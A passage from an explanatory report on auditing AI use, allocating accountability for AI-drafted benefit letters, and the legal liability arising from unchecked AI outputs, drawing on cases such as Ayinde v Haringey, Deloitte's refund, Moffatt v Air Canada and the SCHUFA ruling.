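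California has instead regulated the auditors. Under AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main duties from the state's official digest. Auditors must not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they must give the company a signed report. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined a covered audit as one that another state statute requires. If the final law kept that definition, it controls who may carry out such audits but does not itself require any.

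The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it.

The benefits agency would learn little about its own letters from any of these audits, even if a supplier offered it a developer's clean audit report. An Illinois auditor could find a developer fully compliant while its model left the appeal deadline out of every draft, because a missing deadline is far from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The auditor also would not visit the agency to see how many errors its officers catch.

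Another part of the Illinois Act may be more useful to the agency. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified one. The report must give the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The steward could watch for these reports and retest the drafting system when one appears, though she would still have to ask the supplier whether it had switched to the new model.

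### Objections to audits

Audits of developers can be criticized for testing paperwork. Under the Illinois Act, the company writes its own framework and sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the auditor to assess internal controls and to describe how she did the audit and what she reviewed, so readers can see whether she tested anything or only read documents. But the company may restrict her note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, which could make a thorough test harder. Inside the agency, the remedy is to recheck letters, which the agency has to be willing to pay for.

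The audited company also pays the auditor. The Illinois Act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars the company from making payment depend on the result. It still lets the company choose its auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. California's registry adds the threat of removal, which could make an auditor lose every client rather than one. An earlier version of the California bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final law mentions a ban only while they are taking part in the audit.

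Internal auditors have the same problem, since the agency pays its auditor's salary. The IIA addresses this by having her work for the board rather than for the managers whose work she tests. That protects her from the head of the letters unit, but not from a board that doesn't want to hear about 29 wrong letters. Every few years, the agency could have an outside auditor recheck some of the same letters without seeing her results first.

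The lack of standards may be the hardest problem. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its list of definitions does not specify what those standards are for an AI safety framework. Two competent auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met them. Another California bill, SB 813, would create a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis of one version of the bill.

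Tam's study shows why a published standard helps. When he first tried his method on real census data, it could not reduce the required sample at all. He had set an 8% limit on the relative error of regional estimates without comparing it with any external standard. He then found that the Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes a 25% cut-off for its state and territory estimates. When he adopted that figure, the method cut the required sample by 90%. Tam reported the change, and readers can compare his new limit with the bureau's, so it looks less suspect than changing a limit after a failed test usually does.

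If the agency has no such cut-off to borrow for benefit letters, its board should decide what catch rate counts as a failure, and how large a sample is needed to detect one, before the auditor reads any letters. If managers in the letters unit decided this after seeing her estimate of 40%, they could say that 35% had always been good enough.

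## Who is accountable inside an organisation

An audit can show that about 29 of 980 letters went out with a harmful error, but not who should answer for those errors. Doing a task, answering for it and deserving blame for it are different things, though people often confuse them. The officer who compares a letter with the payment record is doing the task. The head of the letters unit may never see the letter, but she answers for it if she has to explain the error to the claimant, correct it and face any consequences at work. Someone deserves blame only if they did something wrong.

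Accountability is the duty to answer for an error, so a person can be accountable without being to blame. If an employer misreported a claimant's wages and nobody at the agency could have known, the head of the unit still has to explain the error and correct the letter. Conversely, an officer who approved letters unread and has since left the agency deserves blame, but somebody else now has to answer for those letters.

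### The argument from approval

The usual case for holding the officer accountable runs like this:

1. Someone must answer for every output the agency uses.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. The officer who approved the output had the last chance to stop the error.
4. Therefore the officer who approved it is accountable.

Someone clearly must be accountable for each AI-generated output, because otherwise a claimant who receives a wrong letter has nobody to explain or correct it. That person need not have approved the output. The agency uses thousands of meeting notes that nobody approves, because checking them takes more effort than it saves, and someone must still be accountable for them.

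The claim about AI systems is also sound. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents involving automated systems, accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because society cannot hold machines to account in a way that serves justice. The agency can't discipline its drafting system, and the system loses nothing by generating an apology. However, many others besides the officer could be held accountable, including the supplier, the manager who bought the system, the steward, the custodian and whoever decided how many letters each officer checks. Elish observes that "human error" usually means an error by the operator, not by the system's designers.

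The argument also relies on the unstated premise that whoever had the last chance to stop an error is accountable for it. That premise can't be right as it stands. A claimant who knows her wages might have spotted a wrong earnings figure in time to phone the agency. She would then have been the last person able to prevent the harm, but nobody would hold her accountable for the letter.

A more plausible rule adds two conditions that philosophers commonly attach to blame: the person knew or should have known about the error, and she had enough control to prevent it. An officer who can't open the payment record may, through no fault of her own, be unaware of an error. An officer who has only a minute to check each letter, or no power to refuse it, may lack control.

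### Blame for the nearest person

Elish calls the result of ignoring those conditions a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a vital tank, so the operators relied on misleading readings. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the clogged pipe that started the accident had caused problems for weeks and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

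Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them. This aircraft still had the old ones. Elish adds that regulators certified an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that counted as the pilot's alone.

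The agency could create the same problem on paper if it accepted a weak drafting tool because officers review the letters. Every error that reached a claimant would then count as an officer's failure, while the tool would still meet its standard. The FRC's guidance allows audit firms to accept a weaker tool in exchange for human review.

A person can deserve part of the blame for an accident and still receive more than their share. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, there were concerns that the safety driver had been looking at her phone or streaming video, but the car's software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

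These are selected accidents, and Elish studies press coverage and public perceptions, so her work doesn't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the accidents became public. A missing appeal deadline may also go unnoticed for months. But the log contains the officer's name from the first day, so a manager who wants a quick answer can blame the officer.

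Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes four experiments in which people blamed a human more when a manual mode existed. Observers assign more responsibility to someone who could in theory have taken control, even if she lacked the time or ability to do so. A "refuse" button might therefore increase the blame an officer receives without giving her more control. The article also cites a Boston University study suggesting that blame can depend on whether the AI system is described as a tool or as an employee. Both findings concern whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame.

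### Responsibility without authority

The officer's difficulty begins before anything goes wrong. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) examines a hypothetical computer consultant that gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the solution. Woods calls this a double bind of responsibility and authority, and expects people to escape it in one of two ways. Some will always reject the machine's answer, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others will stop exercising judgement and never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

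An officer at the agency who refuses a sound letter delays a claimant's money and misses her target, and everyone can see that she caused the delay. If she approves a bad letter, the error may never be discovered. So she has reason to approve when in doubt, although she remains responsible for what she approves. Woods contrasts this with calling in a human specialist, who usually takes over the authority and the responsibility.

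Woods proposes that the machine supply evidence for a person's decision instead of a finished solution. The agency could partly do this by showing the payment record and the rule on appeals beside the draft, and by letting officers edit it. The double bind is much less severe for an officer who can rewrite a letter than for one who can only accept or reject it. Woods analysed expert systems of the 1980s, and his evidence for the double bind comes from observations in other people's studies rather than an experiment of his own.

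Senior staff can face a similar mismatch. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports an IBM survey whose sample included 100 senior AI leaders in the UK. Only 16% had full authority over decisions on AI investment, and about one in ten had total control over workforce strategy. Most executives share control of budgets and staffing, so full authority is a demanding standard. But an AI chief who can't hire officers or stop a purchase can do little about overloaded checking. CIO Dive reports that chief information officers are held responsible for AI but often can't see what it did. Making more senior staff accountable therefore helps only if they have the power and information to fix the problem.

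### A check that excuses a poor tool

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. Suppose the agency's drafting system often omits the appeal deadline. A legislator asks whether the system is safe to use, and the agency replies that an officer approves every letter. The reply is true and reassuring, but it leaves out how many of these omissions the officers catch. It may also end the discussion before anyone asks why the agency bought a system with this flaw.

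In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight. They say accountable people need the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend use. They present this as an ethical argument. Most of the paper is a mathematical proof about automatic filters for language models, which does not establish these claims about human oversight.

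Despite this objection, the officer's check is still worth doing because it prevents far more loss than it costs. But the agency has to justify the tool by the error rate that remains after checking, and compare that rate with those of alternatives such as a fixed template. It can't cite the check itself as evidence that the tool is good enough.

### Whether signing makes people careful

Defenders of named approval can accept all this and still want the officer's name on the letter. She may read more closely if she knows she will have to explain any mistake. And if the drafter, the officer and the steward share responsibility for a missing deadline, each can truthfully say that another might have caught it. Bara warns that teams with unclear ownership learn to avoid blame instead of learning from errors, and proposes that every AI output have a named human owner.

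Court cases show that a signature does not guarantee a careful reading. In the Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides signed filings they had not reviewed, although their professional standing was at stake. In the study by He and colleagues, software reviewers roughly doubled their silent approvals as their workload grew, even though the records identified them individually.

However, this evidence cannot show whether signing helps. Judgments about invented citations don't include lawyers who read their briefs properly because they had to sign them, and the software study did not compare named reviewers with anonymous ones. Oregon's sign-off test, which is based on whether the reviewer is willing to bear the blame, also relies on the untested assumption that signing helps.

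The agency could test this with planted errors. For a few months, it would randomly assign some letters to officers who sign by name and others to officers whose approval it records only under the team's name. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted errors in each group. It should also count the sound letters that officers reject, because Woods's double bind suggests that some people respond to fear of blame by rejecting too much.

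### One harmful letter, four causes

Suppose a letter tells a claimant that her payment is going down but doesn't tell her that she has a month to appeal. She has good grounds for an appeal, but she misses the deadline and loses her tenancy. Who is accountable depends on how the letter came to be sent.

In one version, the officer clicked "approve" without reading the letter. She had forty letters that day, the payment record open and the authority to refuse. Because she had both knowledge and control, she deserves blame and has to answer to her manager. A colleague who skipped the same check on a letter that happened to be right did the same wrong, but no complaint will reveal it. The agency should therefore look for unread approvals instead of waiting for one to cause harm. If the log had recorded for months that this officer approved forty letters in eight minutes, the steward also has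 to explain why nobody acted on it.

Now suppose the officer had 400 letters to approve that day. In seven and a half hours, she would have about 67 seconds for each. The agency's three-minute minimum check would take 20 hours. In Lijo's search model, she would find about one error in five. If 20 of the drafts contained a harmful error, about 16 of them would go out.

Most of the accountability here moves to whoever set the workload. That may be the unit's manager, or senior management if they refused the manager's request for more officers. The officer should still have told someone that she could not do the checks. If she did, and her manager told her to carry on, she deserves little blame for the missed deadline. She deserves more if she ticked a box to confirm a check she had not done, because that false record made the overload harder to discover.

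If the steward had instead put these letters in a tier with no check, no officer would have approved the letter, so nobody could be held accountable for approving it. The steward would be accountable for the choice of tier, along with anyone who approved that choice. She would struggle to defend it, because on the agency's figures an unchecked letter has an expected loss of £1,000. How much blame she deserved would depend on what she knew. She would deserve less if she had set the tier for letters confirming a change of address and caseworkers had started using the same template to cut payments without telling her. If she had recommended a check and a director had overruled her to save money, the director would be accountable and deserve most of the blame.

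An agency can reasonably leave a tier unchecked. For example, it has good reason to accept the risk that an error in a meeting note will annoy a colleague. If that happens, the steward answers for the decision not to check, but the error isn't necessarily anyone's fault.

Finally, suppose that the officer noticed the missing deadline, added it and approved version 3, but the custodian's mailing system sent version 2. This error happened after her approval, so she no longer had the last chance to stop it. The custodian answers for sending the wrong file. He probably deserves blame if he never set the system to compare fingerprints, which takes little effort. If he asked for that change and a manager postponed it, much of the blame moves to the manager. The claimant still has a letter with the officer's name at the bottom, and the officer can't show that she approved a different version unless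 the custodian kept version 3 and the record of its approval.

The claimant should not have to work out what caused the error. Whatever the cause, one person at the agency should explain the error to her, send a correct letter and find out whether the agency can accept a late appeal. Whether the agency also owes her compensation is a legal question.

### Whom business leaders hold responsible

UK business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI-informed decision goes wrong. In a GWI survey reported by ITPro, 34% said responsibility is shared, while 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee using the output.

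GWI sells research data, so it gains if leaders distrust AI's answers. Its chief executive used the results to recommend basing decisions on "representative evidence from real people at scale". ITPro does not report how many leaders GWI surveyed or how it chose them, so the figures are weak evidence of what UK leaders in general think.

The polling company Opinium surveyed 200 senior managers at UK businesses with at least 100 employees between 15 July and 3 August 2026 for ABBYY, which sells AI software for processing documents. Among those whose businesses used AI, 35% thought that the organisation and the vendor should share responsibility for harmful or incorrect outputs. Another 27% chose the organisation, 19% the vendor, 10% regulators and 9% the end user. With no more than 200 answers, the larger figures could be off by about seven percentage points by chance. As a vendor, ABBYY has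 an interest in how people answer.

About a third of leaders in each survey favoured shared accountability. In one survey 20% chose the individual user, and in the other 9% did, but "end user" might mean a customer as well as an employee. More importantly, neither survey's answers separate explaining an error from deserving blame or paying for it. A leader who chose "shared" might think that the officer should answer for her check and the agency should pay the claimant, or might not have considered how to divide the responsibility.

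Boards often seem to have formal responsibility for AI risk. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports another IBM survey, of more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in which 98% had formally assigned this responsibility at board level. Yet BSI (2026), a standards and professional services company, finds that accountability for AI remains fragmented in most organisations. Both can be true, because a board can accept responsibility for AI risk while nobody below it knows who may stop a batch of AI-generated letters.

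### What a defensible allocation needs

The agency should name one owner for each use of AI, such as drafting letters that cut payments. Bara's named owner for every output helps trace a particular approval, but an officer who owns forty letters can't see that a deadline is missing from hundreds of them across the agency. The owner of the use is accountable for such repeated errors and for the explanation the claimant receives. She needs the power to change the workload or halt the drafting. If the steward lacks that power, the head of the letters unit should be the owner, and the steward, the custodian and the officers should answer to her for their own work.

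Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose something similar for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents. Their minimum includes a business owner, a technical owner, an audit trail, rules for passing problems upwards and a way to shut the system down. They have not tested this conceptual framework in companies. If the agency named two owners, it would also have to decide which of them answers to the claimant.

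Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, doubts that naming an owner achieves much. Drawing on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, Smith argues that effective governance depends more on building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. The case of the officer with 400 letters supports this, since naming her manager as the owner would change nothing if the manager could neither hire staff nor slow the drafting. But naming an owner takes almost no effort, and the agency needs to do it as well as grant the authority, because otherwise each manager can assume that the complaint is somebody else's responsibility.

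Officers also need authority to refuse workloads as well as single letters. An officer who has 400 letters but time to check only 40 should be able to return the other 360 to the owner, who can then find more staff, delay the letters or ask senior management to accept a lighter check. Delay may harm claimants whose payments are due to rise, but returning the letters leaves the decision to someone who can act on it. In IBM's survey of AI leaders, the fifth with the best results were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust or pause an AI system without major disruption. This does not show that the ability to pause caused the results, but it suggests that such authority need not prevent good results.

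Senior management then has to accept, in writing, the errors that each tier lets through. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy should state which errors it tolerates, at what rate and in what use, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong. At the rates the audit suggested, about 300 of the agency's 10,000 letters a month will go out with a harmful error. A director can accept that number, pay for better checking or stop using AI for these letters. If she accepts it, she is accountable for the error rate. An officer who checked a letter properly but missed a difficult error should not be blamed for it, though she is still accountable for any check she skipped.

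The director would be accepting harm that falls mostly on claimants, who have no say. Her approval therefore should not let the agency drop its minimum checks. It should also lapse when the supplier changes the model or an audit finds more errors than she accepted, so that she has to look at the new error figure and decide again.

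## What follows in law when an unchecked output causes harm

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or exposure to a legal penalty. Whether the agency is liable to the claimant who lost her tenancy depends on the country. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on unintended harm from AI under the private law of England and Wales. It concluded that existing law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), and few cases have yet reached the courts.

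If that is right, an English court would ask much the same questions about an inaccurate letter whether a person or an AI system drafted it. A professional may face discipline. An organisation may have to pay damages for its own negligence, an employee's negligence or a breach of contract, and a regulator may fine it. A record of careful checking helps much more against some of these consequences than others.

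### Lawyers who did not check

To discipline a lawyer, a regulator has to show that she broke a professional rule, but not that anyone lost money. The leading English judgment on AI, the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies when they rely on somebody else's research.

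In the first case, a homeless man challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision against him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during such a review, although the Act says only that they "may". The council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, and the man's lawyers replied that the errors were "cosmetic". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. A court can make such an order only if it finds that lawyers acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused unnecessary costs, and that the order is just.

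The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document. In the High Court's view, either she had deliberately cited false cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but it did not decide which. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to prison. The court referred her to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her supervision.

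Records made a large difference to two of the people involved. The reply about cosmetic errors had gone out in a paralegal's name, but emails and call notes showed that the barrister had drafted it and the supervising solicitor had approved it, and the High Court found the paralegal blameless. The barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not show where the false ones had come from. The court asked her regulator to look into the deletion.

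The supervising solicitor had not written the false citations or known about them. He ran an overstretched charity that did not normally check the cases its barristers cited. The court still referred him to his regulator because the council's warning had been clear and his response inadequate. It also wanted the regulator to consider what he had done to check that the barrister was competent for the work.

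The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a bank. The client had researched the law himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results without verifying them. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that do not exist. The solicitor had not known this, so he was not in contempt, but the High Court called his failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator. A barrister had also seen the documents and advised against making the application. The court did not refer the barrister, because he had not put the material before it and the extent of his duty to check the citations was arguable.

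The High Court also found that guidance alone had not been enough. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure that lawyers comply with their duties, and warned that future hearings may examine whether they took those measures.

At least one American appeal court has since imposed requirements on a firm. According to Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they asked to correct the filing. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit similarly thought that its $2,500 penalty would probably have been smaller if the lawyer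 had been more forthcoming.

Using a specialist tool does not remove the duty to check its output. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) had used a product from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk even with trusted suppliers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before they answer.

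A record of checking helps a lawyer mainly by showing that she was diligent and by letting her explain promptly and truthfully if something goes wrong. The record has to concern the document she filed, as the case of the Florida lawyer in *JMOR* shows.

### Counting the cases

Counts of such cases usually come from a database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody relied on content invented by AI. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and does not track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

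eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that Charlotin's list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three a day. The total reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026, a rise of about five a day since December, and the list has continued to grow at about that rate. These figures show how quickly cases are added, not how often AI errors occur, because Charlotin can add old decisions as he finds them, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI errors that no court noticed.

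The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. In the American entries, Vaquill AI found 885 people representing themselves and 587 entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. An overlapping group of 158 had a dollar figure attached, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. These figures mix penalties with awards of the other side's fees. For most lawyers in the database, the public criticism and lost time probably matter more than the fine.

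### Consultants and their clients

A client suing a firm for breach of contract must show that the firm broke a term and, to recover damages, that the breach caused a loss. Whether checking helps the defence depends on what the firm promised. English law usually implies a promise of reasonable care and skill in a contract for services, and a record of careful checking is good evidence that the firm kept it. But if the firm promised a particular result and didn't deliver it, careful checking is no defence.

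The Australian government's dispute with Deloitte was about the quality of the finished report. In December 2024, the government hired the firm to review an IT system used to enforce the conditions of jobseekers' welfare payments. In August 2025, a journalist asked about academic works that the report cited but that appeared not to exist. According to Paoli (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

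Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. Staff had used AI for two "publishing related" jobs at the end of the project. They gave it a list of sources and some draft citations to complete in the right style, and asked it to shorten a summary of a court case. A tool that fills in missing parts of a citation can invent them. Many organisations would still put both jobs in a low-risk tier because formatting and shortening sound harmless, and the agency could do the same with its annual report.

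Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment. In correspondence published by the department (2025), a senior official explained that this payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards. She also cited Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but the official wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI caused the citation errors.

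Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, about 22%, the Finance Department told a Senate hearing (Australian Greens, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). Because payment was linked to quality, the department had a simple ground for requesting that sum. To recover the rest as damages, it would probably have had to show that the errors made the analysis itself less valuable. Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations.

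Deloitte's accounts of its own checking are hard to reconcile. Its September letter described a review that corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter, its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both could be true if somebody reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. Neither account helped Deloitte with the refund, because the department's complaint was about the report it received. The corrected report needed further corrections even after an independent review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records these in a new version in February 2026.

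In June 2026, KPMG International withdrew a public report on how companies use AI agents, which it had produced without a paying client. The report included false case studies about the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* adds that the Financial Times verified the errors and that the organisations named disputed the false claims.

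GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the study's 45 citations and judged only five of them accurate. Another 28 loosely matched a real source but had wrong titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were cited for and found that 14 did not support them. In one of those 14, the "agents" were human staff. Only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with false details. A reviewer who checked only whether each citation was accurate would have learned little about whether the claims were true.

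GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI text, inferred from the pattern of errors that AI had been used. People Matters reported that KPMG had not explained how the errors got into the study. A reader who lost money by relying on the study could try to sue for negligent misstatement, which the taskforce's statement covers, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB. But she would normally have to show that KPMG took responsibility towards her for the study's accuracy, which is difficult when a firm publishes something for the general public. Much the same applies to the agency's annual report, where a wrong refusal rate could do a great deal of harm without giving anyone a good claim.

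### Negligence and the employer

A claimant in negligence has to show that the organisation owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. A documented check can be a complete defence, because the law requires reasonable care rather than perfection. If an officer checked the amount, the regulation and the appeal deadline against their sources but missed an obscure error elsewhere, the officer probably wasn't negligent.

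An American judge, Learned Hand, put reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. This is close to the agency's own test for when a check pays, which also allows for the errors a check misses. English courts don't usually calculate, but they weigh the same things. On its own figures, the agency would struggle to defend sending its letters unchecked.

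The agency's records could also count against it. If the log shows that an officer approved forty letters in eight minutes, the claimant can use it as evidence that nobody read hers. Once an audit has estimated that officers catch only 40% of errors, the agency can't easily argue that it believed its check was working. But stopping audits for that reason would be unwise, since a court may think a careful organisation would have found out that its check was failing.

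The best-known case brought by a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused his application because its policy did not allow a reduction after the journey. A page linked from the chatbot's answer gave the correct policy.

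Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not establish what kind of technology the chatbot used. But its reasoning would make it hard for the agency to blame a claimant who trusted a letter instead of looking up the rules on the agency's website.

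An employer is also vicariously liable for an employee's negligence if it is closely connected with her job, even if the employer recruited and trained her carefully. Evidence that the officer checked the letter properly helps the employer, because it is not vicariously liable if she was not negligent. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't be negligent, so a claimant has to find fault in how people chose, used or checked it. Some duties, called "non-delegable" duties, remain with an organisation after it hands the work to someone else. The taskforce expanded its discussion of these duties in the final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

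The claimant who lost her tenancy might still fail at the first step, which is to show that the benefits agency owed her a duty of care. In *Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed no such duty to a mother and children who alleged that it had mishandled their maintenance, partly because the legislation provided other remedies. If a court applied the same reasoning to the claimant's case, she would have to rely on a late appeal, a complaint or an ombudsman.

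Even if the agency owed her a duty, she would have to prove that she would have appealed in time had she known about the deadline. A court would then probably value the chance she lost. If she had a 60% chance of winning an appeal that would have saved her £20,000, she might recover £12,000. Damages are therefore much harder to recover for a missing sentence than for a wrong fare, although the missing sentence may do more harm.

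### When the human step does not count

In data protection law, human checking can decide which rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result.

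The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts and passed them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

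The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice did not say how often a person would have to depart from a score before it stopped being decisive. The ruling matters to the agency if its system also works out who should lose money. If officers follow the system's recommendation in every case, the recommendation may be the real decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this, because the recommendations could be right. The agency would need evidence that officers examined the cases and could have decided otherwise.

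Uber's evidence of human review was weak in a case the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023. Uber said its staff reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud, but the court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers.

The UK has since put a similar idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people affected by automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If an officer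 cannot explain why a payment fell from £412 to £356, the agency would therefore struggle to show that she was meaningfully involved and to give the claimant the explanation it owes.

A regulator can impose a fine under the GDPR without showing that anyone lost money, but it has to establish a breach. The maximum for breaching people's rights is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after the company automatically refused credit card applications and did not give customers adequate reasons. Individuals can also claim compensation, but they have to prove damage. Once the EU AI Act's duties for organisations using high-risk systems apply, those that neglect them can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

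Records matter more under the GDPR than in negligence, because organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply. A log containing only names and times would do little to show compliance.

### When the supplier pays

If the agency compensates a claimant, it may want the supplier of the drafting system to reimburse it, but its contract will often limit what it can recover. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", before using or sharing them. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Business customers have separate agreements, so the agency would have to read its own.

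A clause like this makes it harder for the agency to argue that the supplier promised accurate letters. If an officer approved a letter without reading it, the supplier can also argue that the agency broke the contract and caused the loss by not checking. A record of careful checking helps the agency answer that argument, but it doesn't help show that the supplier promised accuracy. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, but the agency can't count on this.

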